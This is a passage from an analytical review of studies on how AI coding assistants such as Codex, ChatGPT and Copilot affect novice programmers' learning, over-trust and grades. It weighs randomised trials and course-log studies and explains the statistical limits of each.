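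The group that started without AI did better on both tasks, so it may simply have had stronger programmers. Averaged over the two tasks, completion was 55% with AI and 42% without. The students' belief may well have been right, but the exercise had too few people to show it. Everyone gave the same answer, even students who had just worked without Copilot and had nothing to compare, so the answer can't help a teacher find the students for whom the tool is a problem.

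### What a teacher can use a survey for

Surveys are good for finding false beliefs about what a tool does. In the survey by Amoozadeh and colleagues, 118 of 230 students thought they understood how AI tools behave and knew what to expect next time. A teacher would learn more from a more specific question, such as whether Copilot runs the code it suggests or has access to the exercise sheet. If many students get this wrong, the teacher knows what to explain.

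A teacher can measure over-trust by asking students to estimate how many of a chatbot's answers were correct. Suppose students have used the chatbot on 20 exercises and the teacher knows that 16 of its answers were correct. A student who estimates 19 trusts it too much, and one who estimates 12 trusts it too little. But a student who correctly estimates 16 may not know which four were wrong and may accept all of them. To check for this, the teacher has to test whether students can tell correct code from incorrect code.

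Asking students whether they rely on AI too much works only moderately well. In the pilot by Pitts and colleagues, students' ratings of their own over-reliance correlated at 0.36 with their behavior, which explains about 13% of the variation in that behavior. Students cannot report a mistake they haven't noticed. In Zi and colleagues' test, 29 of the 32 students carried over a wrong answer, but only 3 said it was because they had assumed the code was correct. One student, P7, described using ChatGPT as a tutor, but the recording did not match that account.

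Small differences between classes are not worth interpreting. Individual scores in the survey by Alkhamees and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.80. With that much variation, the averages of two classes of 30 would often differ by 0.2 by chance alone, and a gap of 0.28, like the one between the two Houston courses, would not be unusual.

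## What controlled experiments show about learning

When an AI wrote part of a student's program, a good mark is weak evidence that the student learned to do anything new. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a randomised study of students learning Python and game theory, found that those with an AI assistant tended to get higher assignment scores even if they used it mainly to obtain answers. To find out what students have learned, researchers have to test them without the assistant. The results of experiments that did this seem to conflict, partly because the experiments tested different things.

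### What a fair test needs

A fair test of how AI affects learning randomly assigns who can use it. If students decide for themselves, the weaker ones may choose AI more often and then score lower, even if it did them no harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Because participants chose whether to ask, some of that gap may have existed before anyone saw the AI, so the researchers also had to estimate each person's initial ability.

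Random assignment makes the groups alike only on average, so two groups of 30 students can still differ by chance. If students also take a test at the start, and its scores correlate at 0.7 with the final scores, adjusting for them reduces the uncertainty by about as much as doubling the number of students would.

Both groups must then take the final test without the assistant, preferably after a delay. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates what a person produces with AI from the change in what that person can do alone, and counts a gain as learning only if it lasts after a delay and under different conditions. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), students in an introductory computing course took such a test on paper, in a supervised final exam, about six weeks after a lesson on using AI. But that trial compared different kinds of lesson, so it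 does not show how access to AI affects learning.

The test should also measure skill, by asking students to write or repair a new program rather than recall a detail of an earlier one, such as the condition in a loop. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), for example, students had to solve a new problem alone that used the same concept in a different setting. All three groups in that trial had some form of AI, so it too does not show how students would have done without any.

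### Ten sessions with Codex

An early experiment met most of these conditions. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never written code as text. They first gave everyone a lesson and a test in Scratch, a language in which children build programs from blocks. They then paired learners with similar scores and randomly gave one of each pair access to Codex. These learners could type a request into a box, and the code appeared in the editor.

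The learners had seven 90-minute sessions to work through 45 small tasks. For each task, they first wrote a program, with or without Codex depending on their group, and then both groups modified it without Codex. Instructors checked every submission online and explained what was wrong with the incorrect ones. One day after the last session, and again a week later, everyone took a test with new tasks and no Codex, documentation or feedback.

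| Average score | With Codex in training | Without Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code in training (Codex available) | 80.1% | 44.4% |
| Changing code in training (no Codex) | 66.2% | 58.4% |
| Writing code, one day later | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| Changing code, one day later | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Multiple choice, one day later | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Writing code, one week later | 59.1% | 49.8% |
| Changing code, one week later | 47.5% | 34.8% |
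| Multiple choice, one week later | 44.1% | 34.6% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Learners did much better while they had Codex, and there was no sign of a loss once it was gone. But scores varied so much between learners that a moderate loss could have gone undetected. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on writing code runs from about 16 points worse to 13 better after one day, and from about 7 points worse to 25 better after a week.

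The two groups were also tested on slightly different material, because Kazemitabaar and colleagues left out test tasks on any topic for which a learner had done less than half the training. The last topic, arrays, was finished by 23 of the 33 learners with Codex and 9 of the 36 without it. The Codex group's averages therefore include more questions on a hard topic, which probably made the group look worse than it was. Of the 90 learners, 21 did not finish the study. If both groups started with 45, the Codex group lost 12 and the other group lost 9, which is too similar to suggest much bias.

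Motivation may explain part of the Codex group's higher scores on the test a week later. The learners without Codex skipped 33% of the tasks in that test, while the Codex group skipped 14%. The Codex group was also more eager to continue programming. For a twelve-year-old in an optional coding camp, a tool that prevents discouragement may help learning even if it reduces practice somewhat.

The biggest limitation for a teacher is that the Codex group practised by hand throughout. After writing each program with Codex, they had to read it closely enough to change it, and the researchers acknowledge that learners may have picked up Python this way. The trial therefore tested Codex combined with regular hand practice, and doesn't show what happens to a student who lets an AI write every program and never has to edit the code.

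### Did it matter how they used Codex?

In a second paper from the same project, *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks*, Kazemitabaar, Hou and colleagues (2023) examined the logs of the 33 learners who had Codex. They sorted the submitted programs by how the learners had produced them.

| Approach | Share of tasks | Score for writing the program | Score for then changing it by hand |
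|---|---|---|---|
| One request for the whole solution | 46% | 96% | 62% |
| Several requests, one for each part | 6% | 76% | 55% |
| Hybrid: some parts by hand, some from Codex | 19% | 77% | 73% |
| All by hand | 29% | 63% | 73% |

Learners who asked Codex for the whole solution at once submitted nearly perfect code but were worse at changing their programs than learners who had written at least part of the code themselves. The topic probably explains some of this difference, since learners submitted Codex's code unchanged more often on tasks about loops and arrays, where programs were also harder to change.

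The tests afterwards followed a similar pattern. Learners who used the hybrid approach more often tended to score higher, and those who relied more on single requests tended to score lower, but none of these trends was statistically significant. With 33 learners, a correlation has to be above about 0.34 to reach the usual 5% threshold, so the trends may be real but too weak for a group this size to confirm. Even if they are real, the approach may not have caused them. Writing half a program by hand requires some knowledge of Python, so learners who were already doing well could use the hybrid approach more easily.

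These logs also record what beginners did with wrong code, which research on learning rarely does. Learners kept incorrect code from Codex in 27 of the 72 cases (38%) where they should have deleted it. One learner wrote a program with a logical fault, then pasted the whole task into Codex for help. Codex repeated the faulty code, and the learner replaced the original with this copy and submitted it without running it.

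Geng and colleagues cite a figure from the same logs, that learners submitted 13% of AI-generated code without running it. The 13% refers to 63 of the 485 requests after which learners did not run the code. Those 63 cases are about 4% of all 1,666 requests, and they come from children and teenagers at home, not CS1 students.

### One session with ChatGPT or Google

In a more recent experiment, university beginners did worse after using AI. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, recruited 59 first-year computer science students in or just past their first course. The researchers assigned them roughly at random to use either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off, keeping a similar balance of men and women in each group. Each student had 30 minutes to complete three short functions in C. The students then answered ten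 open questions without seeing their code, and answered the same questions online 48 hours later. Three markers scored each answer without knowing which group the student was in.

| Average of the 55 students analysed | ChatGPT (29) | Google (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the three programs | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Quiz after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |
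| Time spent on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

All the differences in scores and in ownership are statistically significant. Both groups forgot very little in 48 hours, and their rates of forgetting did not differ clearly. The gap in scores was already there when the session ended, so it did not arise because the ChatGPT group forgot the material faster. Answering the quiz the first time may also have helped both groups remember the material, so this trial can't show how much they would have forgotten without it.

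The quiz partly tested students' memory of one session. It mixed general programming questions with questions about special cases and details of the programs they had just submitted. The first question asked students to recall a line of their own code. Immediately after the session, 85% of the Google group recalled it accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Based on the published counts, this question accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap between the groups. People naturally remember a line better if they wrote it themselves, and a student who forgets the line can still know how to write another.

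Bergh and colleagues do not report a separate score for the general questions, so the size of the loss in programming knowledge is unknown. A stronger version of the experiment would have asked students to write a fourth function without help two days later.

The ChatGPT group may also have learned less because it spent about a third less time on the tasks. On the last task, it averaged 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 for the other group. The researchers did not adjust for this difference because ChatGPT caused the students to finish sooner, so an adjustment would have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. The unadjusted result is relevant for a teacher who assigns everyone the same three exercises. But if students spent the eight minutes they saved on another exercise, some of the loss might disappear.

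The average also combines different uses of ChatGPT. Fifteen of the 29 students pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The researchers noticed this only during the study and did not compare the two groups' quiz scores. One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor by asking it for questions and hints, but the conversation kept repeating itself without progress and the student ran out of time. The analysis excludes this student because they never reached the third task.

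The ownership figures measure how students felt about the code, not what they learned. They suggest that many students knew how much ChatGPT had done. Only 2 of the 29 students who used ChatGPT claimed to be the sole author, compared with 13 of the 26 who used Google. Students can still misjudge how well they understand code they know they did not write.

### Experienced programmers learning a new library

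*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether AI helps people learn a new skill faster or gets in the way. Most of the 52 participants were professional or freelance programmers. All had used Python for more than a year, and 29 had at least seven years of coding experience. They were beginners only at using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before.

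The researchers randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone had web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each second while other functions run. Immediately afterwards, they took a 14-question quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding how the library works.

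Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that works out at roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. An earlier pilot with 20 people found a difference of 1.7 standard deviations, which shows that very small trials can be misleading.

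The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the tasks, with no significant difference, so a shorter session cannot explain the AI group's lower scores, though it might in the experiment by Bergh and colleagues. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by resolving these errors. That is plausible, but they did not plan the comparison of question types in advance or assign people to encounter more or fewer errors.

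The researchers watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Pattern of use | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Only asked for code and used it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
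| Started with questions, then left all the code to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The first three patterns seem to have preserved learning. The 12 people who followed them averaged 69%, about the same as the 67% average in the group without AI, while the other 12 AI users averaged 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been quicker learners to begin with. Comparing the best half of the AI group with everyone in the other group is also unfair. They should be compared with people in the group without AI who would have used it in the same way, but nobody can tell who those people are. If those people were the stronger half of their group, they probably scored above 67%.

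The slowest pattern, repeatedly asking the AI to fix code, also had the lowest scores. Doing this may prevent learning, or people who understand little may need to ask more often. Either way, a teacher who sees a student doing it has good reason to step in, but the table doesn't show that banning such requests would raise the student's score.

Quiz scores did not differ noticeably between participants who pasted the assistant's code and those who typed it out by hand, although each group had only nine people. This is weak evidence against Prather and colleagues' idea that typing out a suggestion by hand (a "slow accept") may help a student learn.

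It was also hard to keep the control group away from AI in the pilots. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, a stricter warning reduced this only to about 25%. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A teacher who compares two halves of a class on homework can expect the same problem. If a quarter of the group without AI secretly use it, and it affects them as much as it affects the group with AI, the measured effect will be three quarters of the real one.

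### Faster work on existing code

Students later have to add features to programs someone else wrote, and Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues studied this task in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025). Ten third- and fourth-year students worked on a web application of about 3,800 lines. Each added one feature without Copilot and then a similar feature with it.

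With Copilot, students finished the first part of the feature 35% faster and passed an average of 6.3 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They also spent much less of their time writing code and searching the web. However, every student worked without Copilot first, so some of the improvement may have come from already knowing the application. Shihab and colleagues varied which feature came first, but this only controls for differences in difficulty between the two features.

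Nobody tested the students afterwards, so the experiment measured performance, not learning. In interviews, students worried that they did not understand how or why Copilot's suggestions worked. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) measured understanding on similar tasks. Participants were much more productive with Copilot, but their comprehension scores did not improve correspondingly, and those who gained most in productivity did not clearly gain more in comprehension.

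A meta-analysis of programming education studies by Alanazi and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Bergh and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Students with AI tools worked faster and scored higher on their tasks, but showed no significant advantage in learning. The tools may still affect learning, because an average near zero can result from gains in some courses and losses in others.

Even an AI assistant built for teaching may not measurably improve learning. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which students solved a programming task with no AI, with a general chatbot, or with an AI tutor that gives advice without revealing the solution. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise and were less frustrated than the group without AI, but neither learned more.

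### Why the results differ

The four main experiments meet different parts of the standard for a fair test.

| Experiment | Random assignment | Final test without AI | Delay | What the final test measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Yes, within matched pairs | Yes | One day and one week | Writing and changing new programs, and concepts |
| Bergh and colleagues | Roughly, balanced by gender | Yes | None and 48 hours | Concepts and details of the session's programs |
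| Shen and Tamkin | Yes | Yes | None | Debugging, reading code and concepts |
| Shihab and colleagues | No, Copilot always second | No | None | Progress with Copilot available |

The Codex trial has the best test of skill, and it found no significant loss. This does not show that the other two trials found only losses of memory, because the trials also differed in how easily they could detect a loss. Scores in the Codex trial had a standard deviation of about 31 points, roughly twice that of the quiz scores in the ChatGPT experiment. If Codex had caused a 12-point loss in writing code after one day, similar to the loss on the first ChatGPT quiz, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding it statistically significant.

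Learners also used the saved time differently. Those with Codex moved on to the next task early, so by the end many had practised topics that the others never reached. Students with ChatGPT had only three tasks and stopped sooner. An assistant that halves the time for each exercise could therefore help students in a self-paced course and harm them in one that sets a fixed number of exercises.

Age may matter too, probably mostly because older learners can do more without help. In the Codex trial, the children without Codex were often stuck. They scored only 44% on writing code in training, and they saw the correct solution if they skipped a task. The programmers learning Trio could usually work things out by themselves, and 22 of the 26 without AI finished both tasks, so using an assistant could deprive them of more useful practice.

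The tools also differed. Codex returned code without explanation, and one learner complained about this. ChatGPT and the assistant in the Trio experiment could explain their code, but only some people asked them to. None of the three trials tested how inline suggestions, which appear without a request, affect learning. Shen and Tamkin expect such suggestions to reduce learning more because people don't have to think about what to ask.

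Experiments outside programming give stronger evidence that the design of the assistant matters. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. The researchers assigned each version at random, so the students' own choices cannot explain the results.

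Access to an ordinary assistant doesn't always lower later scores either. Fan summarises another trial, by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had used an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, and most of the gain was still there a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts kept their gains, while those who used it to generate text lost theirs. That last comparison has the same weakness as the six patterns in the Trio experiment, because people chose how to use the tool.

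### A loss of learning without over-trust

All of these trials vary whether people have AI or what kind they have. None varies whether people accept wrong code, so the trials provide only indirect evidence about the harm from over-trust. Fan similarly distinguishes the help researchers assign from the share of the thinking learners then do themselves. Researchers can randomise the help, but they can usually only observe how much of the thinking learners do.

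Correct code can also prevent learning. Four programmers in the Trio experiment only asked for code and used what they got. They finished fastest and encountered few or no errors, but they learned little about the library, averaging 39% on the quiz. This was not over-reliance, because the code worked and the task required it. They may not have over-trusted the assistant either, since a good deal of trust was justified on these tasks. In the Codex trial, too, the tool could solve 41 of the 45 tasks from the original instructions, so a learner could copy nearly everything and rarely accept a fault.

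Accepting a wrong suggestion may not always reduce learning. A student who accepts a faulty loop, sees the program fail and works out why gets some of the debugging practice that the programmers without AI got in the Trio experiment. If the student never notices the fault, they may learn something false. How much the mistake harms learning probably depends on whether the student finds it and who fixes it.

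Poor learning may in turn cause over-reliance. If using AI leaves students worse at debugging, they will be less able to spot wrong suggestions and may accept more of them, even if their trust stays the same. The large gap on the debugging questions makes this plausible, but the researchers did not then ask participants whether they would accept new AI code.

The Codex logs record both the wrong code that learners kept and how the same learners did on later tests, which is some of the information needed to connect the two. Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared test scores only with the four approaches to writing code, not with the wrong code learners kept. With 33 learners and 27 cases of wrong code kept, that second comparison would be suggestive at best.

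## What grades and logs from whole courses show

The randomised trials lasted one to ten sessions, and most participants had no grade at stake. A course lasts a whole term, and its students have deadlines, marks and other subjects to worry about. Data from courses can therefore show how students use AI when they have reasons to take shortcuts. But these data are much weaker evidence of how AI affects learning, because students choose how much to use it.

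If weaker students use AI more, this self-selection can link heavy use to low grades even when AI has no effect. Suppose skill at the start of a course correlates at −0.5 with AI use and at 0.7 with exam scores. If AI has no effect and no other differences matter, AI use and exam scores will still correlate at −0.5 × 0.7, or −0.35. The bias can also go the other way if the keenest students use AI most, because their good grades can hide some harm from AI.

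### Two early studies

*Self-Regulation, Self-Efficacy, and Fear of Failure Interactions with How Novices Use LLMs* (Margulieux, Prather and colleagues, 2024) followed a CS1 course at Towson University in the United States from January to May 2023. Students could use AI as they wished, and on six assignments they reported what they had used it for. The main analysis covers 40 students.

| Use of AI | Average share of students | Correlation with college grades so far | Correlation with grade in this course |
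|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code faster | 46% | −0.42 | −0.45 |
| Solving one part of the problem | 63% | −0.41 | −0.37 |
| Solving several parts | 50% | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| Understanding the problem | 67% | −0.55 | −0.57 |
| Explaining code | 66% | −0.61 | −0.59 |

Asking for explanations was linked to low grades at least as strongly as asking for solutions was. Students may ask for explanations when they are lost, which would account for this. The last two columns support this reading, because the uses most common among students with low college grades were also most strongly linked to low grades in the course. If the correlations measured harm from AI, we would expect a weaker link for explanations, since they leave the student more of the work.

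High school grades are even better evidence of self-selection, because students earned them before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Students with higher grades tended to turn to AI later in solving a problem (correlation 0.50). The students who went on to use AI most were also less confident in their programming at the start of term, averaging 2.77 compared with 3.31 for the lightest users, and they were more afraid of failing.

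Margulieux and colleagues conclude that the lower grades most likely reflect differences between students that existed before the course. That probably explains much of the link between AI use and lower grades, but 40 students are too few to rule out some additional harm from AI.

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education and Student Learning* (Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič, 2024) describes a study of 32 second-year students in Slovenia who knew some web programming but were new to React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. For nine weeks, the students worked on four assignments with any AI tool they liked. In the tenth week, they had two hours to write a similar application under supervision, with web search but no AI. After receiving their grades, they rated how much they had used AI for writing code, finding bugs and getting explanations.

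Students who reported using AI more to write code or debug got significantly lower grades. Using AI for explanations had a weaker, non-significant correlation with grades, but 32 students are too few to separate two moderately different correlations. The results are therefore weak evidence for the common advice to ask AI for explanations and not for code.

The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a negative link. With 32 students, a correlation of about −0.30 is statistically significant on such a test, while a two-sided test requires about −0.35. When a reviewer asked whether weaker students had used AI more, Jošt and colleagues replied that they did not have the students' consent to look at earlier grades. The study therefore can't separate the effect of AI from self-selection. The final task may also have tested speed, since the researchers estimated its solution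 at 915 lines, or nearly eight lines a minute.

### Requests for code and requests for explanations

A larger study found much weaker links and no advantage for explanations. For *Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course*, Lepp (2026) surveyed 210 of the 316 students in a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The students had already taken an introductory Python course. The Java course allowed AI for homework but banned it in the two programming tests and the final exam. In week 11, students reported how often they had used AI for different purposes.

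| Reported use of AI | Correlation with test 1 | Correlation with test 2 | Correlation with final exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Debugging | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Explanations | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.12 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than 4% of the variation in students' ranks. The correlations for the three uses are almost the same, so the survey is no reason to expect better results from students who say they mostly ask for explanations.

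Lepp also sorted students into five groups by their pattern of AI use and found no significant differences in their scores. Lepp concludes that unguided AI use neither improves nor harms results, but warns that the groups may have been too small to reveal small differences. They may also have been too small to reveal a fairly large one. On the second test, students who never used AI averaged 13.1 points out of 16 and the heaviest users averaged 11.1, a gap with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 4.4 points.

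Grades in the earlier Python course did not differ clearly between the groups, so prior skill explains less here than at Towson. But the heaviest users found the homework harder than non-users did and rated their understanding lower. They may have used AI because they were struggling with Java, or understood less because AI did more of the work.

One of the five groups rarely asked for code but often asked for explanations and help with debugging. Its members agreed most with the statement that they trust AI's code more than their own, averaging 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 among non-users. This isn't necessarily over-trust, because when Lepp and Kaimre gave chatbots Java tests of this kind, the chatbots usually outscored the students.

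All three studies relied on students' own reports, in which "explanation" can mean different things. P7 asked ChatGPT for instructions and copied the program that came with them, and could honestly have called this asking for an explanation. Logs avoid this problem because they record the actual requests.

Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2026), in *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, analysed such logs from 18 students at a Dutch high school, most of them beginners. For requests made before the midterm exam, the share in which a student sought a solution had a correlation of −0.85 with the exam grade. The share in which a student sought understanding had almost no correlation with it (−0.05).

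The first correlation is extremely strong, but it comes from one small class. In a second class of 19 at another school, the corresponding correlation with the final exam was only −0.26 and could have been due to chance. Copying finished answers is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to guide students without giving solutions. Students who pasted in the question may have had no idea how to start.

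Students who made more requests also tended to have lower midterm grades (−0.50). This link was no longer statistically significant after Valle Torre and colleagues controlled for programming experience, but the p-value rose only from 0.034 to 0.084. The change is consistent with self-selection but doesn't prove it.

### Three years of one Python course

*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether beginners delegate more to AI as they get used to it. The study followed 248 students, nearly all in their first year, who took the same introductory Python course in Japan in 2023, 2024 or 2025. The course provided a GPT-based chatbot and logged every conversation. The researchers also had results from 39 students who took the course in early 2023, before AI use was common there.

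| | Before AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 39 | 62 | 126 | 60 |
| Very familiar with AI at the start | – | 5% | 47% | 60% |
| Already using AI at the start | – | 37% | 64% | 92% |
| Requests per student per week | – | 3.05 | 4.68 | 4.75 |
| Share of requests to write code | – | 43% | 8% | 17% |
| Share of requests to check code | – | 8% | 52% | 23% |
| Average assignment score | 96.5 | 96.3 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
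| Average final grade | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.04 | 4.30 |

Students asked for more help after 2023, but a much smaller share of their requests was for code. In 2025, the most common request was for help with an error message (36%). Students also moved between errors, explanations, fixes and checks in more varied orders. Ma and colleagues see this as a shift from getting answers to working with the AI step by step.

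That reading is plausible, but the logs cover only the course's own chatbot. By 2025, nearly all students were already using AI when they arrived, so some may have asked another tool for whole programs and used the logged one for smaller questions. The 2023 percentages may also come from very few requests. According to the paper, the researchers coded 2,782 interactions, but the percentages fit samples of about 75 requests from 2023, 178 from 2024 and 434 from 2025. A fall from 43% to 8% would be large even in samples this small, though a few very active students could account for much of it.

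More requests to check code are not clearly a good sign either. A student who writes a program and asks the chatbot whether it is right has done more of the work than one who asks for the program. But the student still relies on the AI to judge the code, and judging code is the skill that protects against over-reliance.

In this course, students had few chances to accept wrong answers. Each year, the researchers rated 96% to 100% of the sampled replies technically correct. A more common problem was a correct reply that didn't help, for example because it used techniques the course had not taught.

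Assignment scores did not differ significantly across the four groups, and final grades were similar. These results are weak evidence about learning. Students could resubmit assignments until they passed all the tests, and the average score was already 96.5 before AI, so there was almost no room for improvement. Final grades would be more useful if the paper reported how much of them came from unaided work.

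AI models also improved between the years, students arrived with more experience of them, and the 2024 class was twice as large as the others. The curriculum stayed largely the same, but two instructors shared the teaching in the three AI-supported years. Any of these changes could have affected how students used the chatbot, and harms and benefits could have cancelled each other out in the grades.

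### How often first-year students delegate

*Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) analysed 962 requests that 105 first-year students in a University of Sydney course recorded in AI journals over ten weeks. The course taught software engineering with Power Apps, a tool for building applications with little code, and assumed no programming experience. The journals did not affect marks.

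The researchers counted a request as delegation if the student passed on the task without adding anything of their own, for example by pasting in the assignment or just writing "fix it". Students delegated in 15.8% of requests.

The paper describes the other 84.2% of requests as containing some contribution from the student. This is generous, because about a quarter of all requests were general questions, such as "What is a primary key?", that require little thought about the project. In the remaining 59%, students asked for a specific component, set requirements, asked the AI to examine something they had built, or explored different designs.

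The true rate of delegation was probably higher than 15.8%, because students chose which conversations to record and may have left out the ones that looked worst. The number of recorded requests also fell from 187 in the first of these weeks to between 58 and 75 a week in the second half of the term. On the other hand, the researchers judged each request without looking at earlier ones, so a bare "try again" counted as delegation even if the student had just explained the problem carefully.

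The same student often behaved very differently from one request to the next. Shakiba and Chaffey looked more closely at 27 students who had kept journals in at least half of the weeks. Twenty-one of them delegated at least once, but delegation was the most common type of request for only six. Differences between students accounted for 32% of the variation in how much they contributed, and the other 68% was between requests from the same student.

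A teacher can therefore learn a lot about a student from a term of requests, though little from a single bad one. The 27 students averaged about 22 requests each. If each student's requests vary independently around a personal average, about 91% of the variation between students' 22-request averages reflects lasting differences between them (22 × 0.32 / (1 + 21 × 0.32) = 0.91). The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because requests in the same conversation tend to be alike.

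Deadlines probably had only a small average effect on how often students delegated, although a substantial effect remains possible. Students delegated in 19.8% of requests in weeks with a deadline and 13.3% in other weeks. But some students made far more requests than others, and when the researchers accounted for this, the odds of delegation were only 1.28 times as high in deadline weeks (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.75). Among the 27 regular journal keepers, 12 delegated more in deadline weeks, eight delegated less and seven showed no change.

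The stage of the project had a clearer influence. While planning, students mostly explored possible designs, and once they had something to test, they more often asked the AI to examine it. Teachers comparing students' requests should therefore use ones from the same stage. The study did not link requests to grades, so it can't show whether the students who delegated more also learned less.

### Working without the AI

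Beginners don't always use an AI when they can. In Adeeb and Muldner's *How Do Novice Programmers Solve Code-Tracing Problems When ChatGPT Is Available?* (2025), novices who had just learned about for loops from ChatGPT worked through four programs while thinking aloud. They traced the loops more independently than expected.

The participants' independence is good evidence that having an AI available does not by itself make beginners depend on it. But this was a lab task, and tracing a short loop is very different from writing a program because you can start at the first line and work forward, while a student with an empty file may not know what to write first. The participants also had to explain their thinking to a researcher, which may have encouraged them to try for themselves.

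The Dutch and Sydney records fit this more mixed picture. Before the midterm, students in the Dutch class most often asked for help understanding a concept (25% of requests), and they pasted in the exercise less often (19%). Many students evidently use AI in both ways.

*Between Tool and Trouble* (Rojas-Galeano, Tejada and Marmolejo-Ramos, 2025), a study from Bogotá, surveyed 20 students in an introductory Java course after a two-part exam. In the first part, they had 90 minutes to write a program for managing cinema listings and could use any AI assistant. A week later, they had 30 minutes to add a small feature without AI. The study can easily be misread as evidence that AI lowers exam results.

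Students said that AI had helped them in the first part, and many reported trouble with syntax and other details in the second. According to the paper, instructors saw students struggle more than the students admitted. But the paper includes no exam scores, and no comparison group did the first part without AI. Students who had written the whole program by hand might have struggled with the second part too, especially in 30 minutes.

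The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match students' answers to their exam work. Statistical tests for links between students' programming level and their survey answers were also inconclusive. The study is useful as an account of how students experienced the exam.

### What a teacher can learn from one class

A participant in the workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) argued that AI-resistant programming assignments are no longer possible. If so, teachers also need some supervised, unaided work. A short test early in the term is especially useful because it measures students' skill before AI use in the course can affect it much.

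The following comparison uses invented numbers for a class of 100. The teacher splits the class in half by score on an unaided quiz in week 3, then uses the chat logs to divide students into heavy and light AI users.

| Students | Number | Average homework score | Average unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quiz score, heavy AI use | 35 | 95 | 52 |
| Low quiz score, light AI use | 15 | 88 | 56 |
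| High quiz score, heavy AI use | 15 | 96 | 72 |
| High quiz score, light AI use | 35 | 95 | 76 |
| All heavy users | 50 | 95.3 | 58 |
| All light users | 50 | 92.9 | 70 |

Heavy AI users did slightly better on homework but 12 points worse on the exam. Among students with similar quiz scores, heavy users were only four points behind. The other eight points arose because most heavy users were already weaker in week 3.

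Even the four-point gap may not be an effect of AI, because students in the same half of the class can still differ in skill, and the weaker ones may again use AI more. The gap is also uncertain. If exam scores within each of the four groups have a standard deviation of 15 points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 10 points.

The difference between homework and exam scores doesn't measure AI use either. Students with low quiz scores and light AI use dropped from 88 on homework to 56 on exams, perhaps because they had more time at home, could resubmit homework or got help from friends. A large drop is a good reason to talk to a student, but it is not evidence of cheating or over-trust.

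A teacher can use chat logs to measure over-reliance more directly. The teacher can run the code in the chatbot's replies through the course's automatic tests and count how often students submitted failing code unchanged. Among students with similar quiz scores, the teacher can then compare each student's share of wrong code accepted with their exam score. As in Rahe and Maalej's experiment, some students will have submitted the code just to test it, so the teacher should also look at what they did after it failed.

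One class is rarely large enough to settle the question. In the invented example, combining four similar classes would halve the uncertainty, so a four-point gap would have an interval from about 1 to 7. But if that takes four years, the tools and the students will probably change in that time, as they did in the Japanese course.

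## How to teach students to check suggestions

Checking AI code often takes a student more time than it saves, so teachers have to show students how to check and give them a reason to do it. Teachers have tried methods ranging from a warning in the first lecture to weekly interviews. Most studies of these methods report what students did and what they thought of it, and few measure whether students became better at judging new code.

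### Warnings and demonstrations

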